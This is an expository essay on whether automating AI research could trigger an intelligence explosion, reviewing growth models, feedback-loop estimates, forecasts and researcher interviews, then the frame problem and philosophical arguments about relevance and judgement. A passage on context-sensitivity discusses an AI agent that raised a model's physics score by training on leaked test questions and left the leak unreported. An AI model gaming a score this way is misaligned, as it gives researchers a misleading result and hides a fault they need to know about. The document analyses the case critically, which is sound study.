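The size of each gain hardly matters by comparison, as two of Ord's examples show. A starts at 1 in both. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or just over two years, A has 620 digits, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't get shorter quickly enough. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. A is about 3 after two years, but it reaches a singularity after roughly a century. The first system is more worrying in the near future, so whether a curve has a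 singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking generation time in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky did. In Solomonoff's version, AI researchers run on the computers they speed up, so successive doublings of speed take 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and the total is again four years. The example still works when progress comes in separate rounds, because the rounds get shorter.

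The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the speed does not double each round. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, ½, ²⁄₉, ⅛ years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains in a new model, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. Ord therefore thinks a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

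This also makes an explosion harder to recognise from measurements. AI's monthly growth rate could rise by ten percentage points every month forever without producing a singularity. Yet under the earlier models, improvement of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would suggest that a singularity was coming.

### More labour or more intelligence

In the derivation of r, a rise in A gives the laboratory more AI researchers, not cleverer ones, so these models describe what Ord calls a labour explosion.

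Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as an example of the problem. If research depends only on the total amount of labour, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing one excellent AI researcher with many mediocre ones.

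Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in ability by converting them into an equivalent number of extra copies. If a cleverer model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. This is convenient, but it assumes that enough extra copies could always make up for a lack of ability.

Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip does on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Research needs many different tasks, and doing more of one cannot fully replace another, so both efficiency and capability have to improve quickly enough for progress to accelerate.

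Suppose AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do new tasks. It can do nine-tenths of the work on a research project, people do the rest, and the project needs every task in fixed proportions. However efficient the AI becomes, the people can at most spend all their time on the remaining tenth, so research runs no more than ten times as fast as it would with the human staff alone. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is higher, but it remains until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

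Now suppose that only capability improves. AI learns to do more tasks, but the chips supply no more labour than before, so the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour across them. Total research can never exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI. As ideas get harder to find, this fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress.

This is more realistic than a simple headcount, but within each task Tadepalli still treats quality as interchangeable with quantity. A model that writes brilliant code counts the same as one that writes adequate code very cheaply. An r above 1 in models like Tadepalli's is therefore evidence that the amount of AI research could explode, but it leaves open whether that research would produce machines far more intelligent than people. Ord, for instance, doubts that unlimited computing power would make present systems good at work whose results can't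 be rated automatically.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put far more people and money into them.

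Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty. They might master a large body of knowledge more easily than people do, but the difficulty comes mainly from the problems themselves, so it remains no matter who works on them. Even a small fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

People who think an explosion is possible accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that the number of AIs doing research would grow as AI improved, perhaps quickly enough to compensate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

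The semiconductor figures provide a check on this reply. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over that period means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. In Solomonoff's example, the researchers become twice as fast with every doubling, so with the extra work the rounds would take 2, 1.14, 0.65 years and so on, instead of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The total would be about 4.7 years instead of four.

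In Jones's model, the same figures imply that β is about a fifth of λ. Benthall's straight-line growth would require β to be twice λ, so ideas would have to get harder to find about ten times as steeply as they did for chips. Diminishing returns as severe as those in Thorstad's semiconductor example would therefore not prevent an explosion if AI supplied all the labour and research needed no other input.

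Those are big assumptions, and estimates for AI software put β much closer to λ than it was for chips. But the calculation shows that a long record of falling productivity doesn't settle whether self-improvement would speed up or fizzle out, because that record comes from a time when better chips did not produce more chip designers.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it concerns the other things that research needs. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut to almost nothing and the rest can't be cut at all, the program runs at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity could similarly limit the speed of an explosion that depended on new hardware.

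An explosion that came from software alone would avoid those delays but have others. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could keep reducing the computing needed for training and experiments, as they have in the past. Laboratories can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Nobody knows how much either method could shorten the delays. Small experiments might reveal little about what works in the largest models, in which case the number of chips needed for a useful experiment would grow with the models.

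Thorstad also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for part of that time it grew faster than exponentially. A 1960 model that fitted past growth well implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Birth rates changed, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Similarly, λ and β need not stay constant as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues note that an acceleration might prove temporary.

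Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows as fast as the resources used to produce it. Over several decades, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

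The examples from games are weaker than they look because, as Ord points out, a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A steady rise in the rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The objection still has force against anyone who treats A as a measure of intelligence, but much less against models in which A is the efficiency of AI labour, because halving the cost of running an AI researcher doubles the number that a laboratory can run.

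### Limits, and the jump before them

All of these curves would eventually reach a limit. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the solar system has only one star to supply energy. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network might be far less capable than some other design could be on the same chips.

Data may set a limit much earlier. Benthall argued that a machine could improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or more quickly, but only until its calculations were perfect or its hardware was at full speed. After that it would need new information about the world, which it couldn't get just by rewriting itself. AI systems can now generate much of their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may still have to wait for experiments.

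A ceiling on A would make its growth follow an S-curve. A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity, but growth could still accelerate if each generation multiplied A by a larger factor than the last. If the factor stayed the same, growth would settle into an exponential. Ord finds a constant factor plausible, and suggests that an explosion might then have several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It would accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential when generations could get no shorter. It would level off later, near a ceiling.

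How far A could rise before then depends on how distant the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden guess that when AI first automates AI research, its software will be between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the best possible efficiency. A person's brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 calculations while growing up and learning a profession. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28, which would make the AI 10,000 times less efficient than a person at learning. The best possible efficiency is higher than a person's, since even an expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject. They admit that their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

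Their model makes the ratio λ ÷ β fall by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when the ratio drops below 1, well before the software reaches the ceiling. In the earlier case with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, the ratio starts at 1.75. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates until the software is about 19,000 times as efficient as at the start. Progress then slows, but it doesn't fall below its original pace until the software is tens of millions of times as efficient as at the start.

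A lower starting ratio makes the acceleration much shorter. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 and the same ceiling, the acceleration ends after the software has improved about 46-fold. So a ceiling billions of times higher than the starting point does not guarantee a long acceleration, because returns may worsen long before the software approaches it.

However, a large jump doesn't require acceleration. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, laboratories would make a decade's worth of progress every year until they reached a limit.

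## How strong the feedback loop is now, and what researchers expect

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better AI agents by one fixed method without getting better at producing improvements. Better agents alone therefore do not show that AI progress is driving further progress. To tell whether progress would accelerate, we need to know how much each gain in AI adds to the research behind the next gain.

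In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the feedback loop. They found it too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it was getting stronger. They had little data, and swapping one published estimate for another can reverse the result.

### Once around the loop

Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips.

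The return to research, λ ÷ β in the growth equations, measures how strongly research effort improves algorithms. It can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a model of a given standard needs a third as much computing to train. They also assume that research effort triples each year, since staff and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. The two growth rates are equal, so the return is 1.

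To link algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of the computing used in training. They assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect.

Nobody has measured how much each additional point adds to research effort, so the researchers calculate how much it would have to add for one doubling of research effort to lead to another. They get about 15 per cent. Doubling research effort would double the efficiency of algorithms, which would add 4.5 points. Those points would roughly double research effort again if each added 15 per cent, but would raise it by only about half if each added 9 per cent.

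### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9 per cent. They assume no gain in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its own staff put the gain from using Claude at about fourfold, which is 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

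The fourfold figure is the weakest part of this estimate. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It was also reported for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would make a point worth 2 to 4 per cent. Anthropic's engineers, however, were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code don't measure research, but if they did, that increase would make a point worth about 14 per cent.

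Another way to estimate the figure does not depend on how productive people feel. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more computing power to run the AI. This helps research only to the extent that research relies on AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by AI labour's share of the research budget. So a point could add 15 per cent only if at least half of the budget went on running AI researchers. Laboratories do not publish the share, but they probably still spend much less on AI labour than on staff and experiments.

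However, 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If the fourfold gain is real and the value of a point rose linearly from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. With METR's twofold gain, it would be worth about 9 per cent.

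### How fast algorithms improve

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Anson Ho and colleagues based the threefold estimate on language models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate progress across the whole process of building a model at 3.5 times a year, while Ho's 2026 estimate is 10 times. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 6 times. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pretraining, at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. The table shows how each estimate would change the threshold if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

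| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 9% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 7% |

At a factor of six a year, the threshold falls to about the level of the estimate, and at a factor of ten the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year because laboratories run so many more agents, which would push the threshold back up.

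Gundlach and colleagues raise a more serious problem for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. They retrained older designs with and without certain innovations and found that most of the gains depended on the size of the training run. According to Tadepalli, they explain a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. A laboratory that stopped adding chips might therefore lose much of the benefit of further improvements in its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they kept making the runs bigger. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, though nobody knows how many they would find.

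Freezing the stock of chips would also slow progress at first. Genewein and colleagues break down the yearly growth in effective computing power into 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, or about 11 times in total. Without new chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. That is less than half the present growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so software would have to improve more than twice as fast to make up for the loss.

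### If AI did all the research

The 15 per cent test describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. If AI did all of it, progress would accelerate whenever the return to research was above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 report for Forethought argued that software alone could cause an explosion, put the return between 1 and 4. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but one of their 90 per cent ranges is 0.4 to 2.7. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83.

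Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This is probably too quick. The estimates put λ at 1.4 on average, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, even with some work duplicated. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some of the progress that came from computing power. With λ at 1 and the same return, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If the estimated return is also too high, the speed-up would take longer or never happen. However, most estimates leave out improvements that laboratories make after pretraining, and including them would raise the return.

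Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is closer to the dividing line. It measures whether AI is getting cheaper and taking over new tasks quickly enough, without assuming that AI does all the research. The computing needed for a given standard of work falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52, because the studies behind the 2.5-fold figure give rates from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold.

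The return for taking over new tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli gets this from METR's record of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. But METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and involve little outside context, so the figure may be a poor guide to the parts of research that need judgement.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

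### The dispute over computing power

Chips for experiments are a large part of the cost of research, but neither Tadepalli's model nor Chan and colleagues' calculation includes them. By one estimate, final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from how AI companies divided their spending as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of zero means that research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding researchers alone achieves nothing. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing.

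Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on what they counted. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean no bottleneck. When they counted experiments close in size to the leading models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean a severe bottleneck. Which estimate applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They also warn that much of the variation in their data comes from companies scaling up their training over time, and that they treat all researchers as equally good.

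Eth and Davidson's reply, that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, works only if experiments can stay small. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms increase what a given amount of computing can achieve by the same factor in a final training run as in an experiment. If experiments must grow with the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can run no more of them than before. Predicting the results of large runs from small ones would be a better way around the problem. Researchers can already do this for some purposes, but nobody knows how widely it will work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the matter by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing, though this would be expensive.

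METR tested how much extra spending on AI agents improves their research results by having them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had also worked on this task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars. When people did the work, each further 1 per cent of speed cost about $2,500, and returns fell off much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that running agents for longer was no substitute for having better ones.

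In practice, laboratories keep adding chips. Better AI brings in revenue, which has been growing about threefold a year at AI companies, and revenue and investment pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of the 15 per cent test, although it strengthens the overall loop. But growth that depends on buying chips is slower than growth from software alone, and easier to obstruct. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

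### Forecasts and how they have changed

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Expected dates have since moved much closer. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

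Forecasters without a stake in an AI company have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study, published by METR in August 2025, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent if AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. Chan and colleagues, extending METR's recent trend, expect AI to be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. The forecasters still thought a threefold speed-up unlikely, although it is much less than many people mean by an explosion.

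Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved forecasts both later and earlier. While the group was writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A year later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

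### Where AI researchers disagree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the reasons behind such expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

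Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

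Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some academics said that raising the subject could damage their reputations. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors, and several people noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. All of this may be true, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either group's opinion.

The interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is. The authors invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and ten of the 25 people interviewed came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The interviews also took place before much of the recent automation. One company researcher proposed a 40-hour task as a milestone and guessed that it was about five doublings away. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview could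 beat people given 40 hours for certain optimisation problems.

Fifteen of the participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Some called the ability AI lacks creativity or research taste. Two thought that AI would easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

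## What sensitivity to context is

Sensitivity to context means being able to tell what matters in a situation. The term is vague until we break it down into at least four abilities: interpretation, judging relevance, meeting unwritten standards, and reframing. A machine could have some of them without the others. AI researchers who doubt that machines can run their own research often say that AI lacks taste or creativity, but those words are also too vague for an engineer to know what a machine would have to do.

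### Four abilities

Interpretation means reading an ambiguous sentence or instruction as its author intended. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same grammar, so readers must rely on what they know about councils and demonstrations. In an earlier version the people asking for the permit were women, so a French translator would have had to choose between *ils* and *elles* for "they".

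Judging relevance means picking out the few facts that bear on a decision from the countless others that don't. Someone carrying a tray of drinks across a room watches for the step and the dog but ignores the curtains, which would become relevant if they caught fire.

Meeting unwritten standards means doing work that people would accept as good, even where nobody has said what that involves. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses this idea to explain why we leave childcare to adults. A child left in charge might let something terrible happen and still truthfully say they had followed every instruction.

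Reframing means noticing that the way someone posed a problem no longer fits the situation. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of a driver who has locked the keys in the car and whose problem seems to be how to get them out. If a friend can bring a spare set, the keys can stay where they are, and if the driver mainly needs to get home quickly, the car may not matter. The driver may also notice a loose window or a wire hanger in the street, which nobody would have listed beforehand as facts about the problem.

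A change of question also led to a discovery in 2017. A gravitational-wave detector at Hanford, in Washington state, picked up a signal that looked like two neutron stars merging, but the software reported nothing from the detectors in Louisiana and Italy. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020) recounts how a scientist named Reed Essick checked the Louisiana data and found the signal there. The software had rejected it because of a glitch, and the Italian detector had missed it because it came from a blind spot. Essick had asked whether the lack of confirmation meant anything, while the software had only checked for confirmation. This single failure of an automatic check is too little evidence for Logan and Braga's conclusion that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence.

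### How the abilities come apart

All four abilities matter in the case of the agent that raised a language model's physics score by training it on the leaked test. The agent took "score" to mean the number the test produces, but the researchers cared about the skill that number was meant to measure. It may have had the size, age, language and source of every collection of pages, but the relevant fact was that one collection included the test questions, and nobody had told it to look for that. A good researcher would also know, without a written rule, that a model's result has to be repeatable on questions it hasn't seen, and that anyone who finds a leak should report it.

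The agent has to reframe the problem if nobody can remove the leak. Suppose the test has been online for years, and every large collection of web pages includes copies of it. Asking which collection gives the highest score is then pointless, and the agent should ask for a new test.

An agent might understand that its employers want a model that is good at physics, yet never think to search for leaks. It might find the overlap but record it as a neutral fact, because its instructions don't list it as a fault. Or it might discard one contaminated collection after another until none was left, without questioning the test. An agent could do well on Winograd's sentences and still fail in any of these ways.

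### The frame problem

Philosophers thought that judging relevance would be especially hard for machines. The difficulty first came up in 1969 as a technical problem in logic, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formulas. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. One formula describes how painting changes an object's colour, and another describes how moving changes its position. The robot can deduce from these that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving the object also changed its colour. Its designers could add a formula specifying that moving doesn't change colour. But with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, they would need almost 100,000 such formulas.

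This is the frame problem in its narrow form, and logicians have more or less solved it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Their solutions let a program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed, such as the robot having moved the object into a pot of paint.

Philosophers then used the name for something much broader. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards many later objections to AI that go by this name as only superficially related to the original problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term, but thought AI had uncovered a deep problem that generations of philosophers had missed.

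Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers then build R2D1, which can label each side effect as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant side effects to a list of things to ignore.

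R2D1 fails because it has to examine each fact before ignoring it, and people don't seem to do this. When Dennett makes a late-night sandwich, he doesn't consider whether mayonnaise dissolves knives. Yet he would change his plan at once if someone told him the turkey was poisoned. The puzzle is how people's behaviour can depend on so many facts without their checking each one.

A designer might tell the robot to consider only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. If the robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it takes the cup out to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear.

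### Rules for applying rules

Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could settle what is relevant. Brey explains the argument with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means spicy. It then needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means spicy in a passage about peppery food. But a waiter might warn a customer that a plate of curry is hot because it has just come out of the oven. The third rule has exceptions, so the program needs another rule to recognise them. Each new rule also depends on context, so the programmer never finishes.

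Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. Dreyfus objected in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that the program would first have to recognise that the situation was a birthday party, and would need another frame for that.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that nobody can limit in advance which facts might matter. He compared working out the consequences of an action to testing a scientific theory, where evidence can come from anywhere. Dreyfus had made a similar point about betting on horses. Bettors usually consider the horse's age and record, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and an experienced gambler who heard about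 it would see that it mattered.

The two arguments are a serious problem for anyone who wants to program relevance by hand. Dreyfus's argument implies that the list of rules has no natural end, and Fodor's implies that the list will leave something out wherever the programmer stops. Faster searching doesn't help much. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to suspect that bananas and mandolins matter before searching.

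Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook things. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how a machine should decide what to overlook. That is true, but McDermott's reply does lower the standard a machine has to meet. To judge relevance as well as people do, a machine doesn't need a guarantee that it has considered everything, since no human researcher has one either. Dennett also pointed out that everyone who wants to explain thinking faces the frame problem, not just AI researchers. If people are physical systems, at least one kind of physical system can cope with it.

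### Systems that learn

Dreyfus's regress applies to programs that look up rules, and today's leading systems don't choose a word's meaning that way. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs fit many examples. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, calculates how much weight to give each surrounding word when it processes a word like "hot". A nearby "oven" can shift the result towards temperature without any rule about ovens. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) notes that AI practitioners often dismiss Dreyfus for this reason, and accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified.

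This reply defeats the regress in its original form. Dreyfus largely anticipated this reply in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay written with his brother Stuart. They allowed that neural networks might show that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a theory of the world, but they thought the problem of relevance would return when a network had to generalise. A network should respond to new cases as it did to earlier cases of the same type, but examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type.

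Suppose engineers train an agent to reject leaked tests, using a thousand examples that are all in English and all still in use. The agent might learn to reject data that repeats test questions word for word, or data that would make a score misleading. Both policies fit all thousand examples. But the first would accept a translated copy of a test and reject an old test that nobody uses any more, while the second would do the opposite. To prefer the second policy, the agent must already tend to treat some similarities as more important than others.

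Designers can build in such a tendency by limiting what a network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the network would then have only the intelligence its designers had given it for one context, and couldn't adapt to others. They suggested that a network might need a brain like ours to share our sense of which generalisations are reasonable. They also suggested that to learn this from its own experience, it would have to have human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

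They were right that examples never settle how to generalise, but the same is true for people, who also learn from limited experience. The case for a body is weaker. Brey thought in 2001 that a network would need millions of processors to generalise as well as a brain, and probably an artificial body to acquire the necessary knowledge. The largest networks have since grown well beyond millions of units, and have learned a great deal about everyday life from text, without a body. People wrote most of that text, so a network that learns to predict it also learns many of the distinctions that people find natural.

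However, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2026) argues in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that language models depend entirely on the achievements of human intelligence, because human writing already divides the world into objects and describes them. Writers also tend to leave out what they consider irrelevant, so learning from their choices may help less in a situation that nobody has written about.

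Written tests of relevance have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the frame problem as a prompt for language models. A good answer is evidence that a model can find the relevant part of its stored information, which is a large part of the problem that worried Fodor. But the prompt's writer has to choose which features of the situation to mention, and a robot outside Dennett's room would have to make that choice itself.

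*The Metaphysics We Train* raises a different objection, that a transformer calculates relevance without caring about anything. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and argue that cognition is fundamentally not computational. Even if they are right about living things, a computer might still identify the same facts as relevant by another method. To show that machines will judge relevance badly, critics need to explain how not caring leads to worse decisions.

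### Reckoning and judgement

Smith tried to explain this in the 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which separates reckoning from judgement. A system reckons when it manipulates representations, such as symbols or the pixels of a photograph, without understanding what they represent. Reckoning can be extremely powerful, and chess programs use it to beat every human player. Judgement, in a definition that Mitchell quotes, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. It therefore requires commitment as well as the ability to decide well where no rule settles the answer.

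Smith's first requirement for judgement is that a system must be concerned with the world itself, not just with representations of it. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example about a USB stick. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. According to Smith, the computer can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in slot A".

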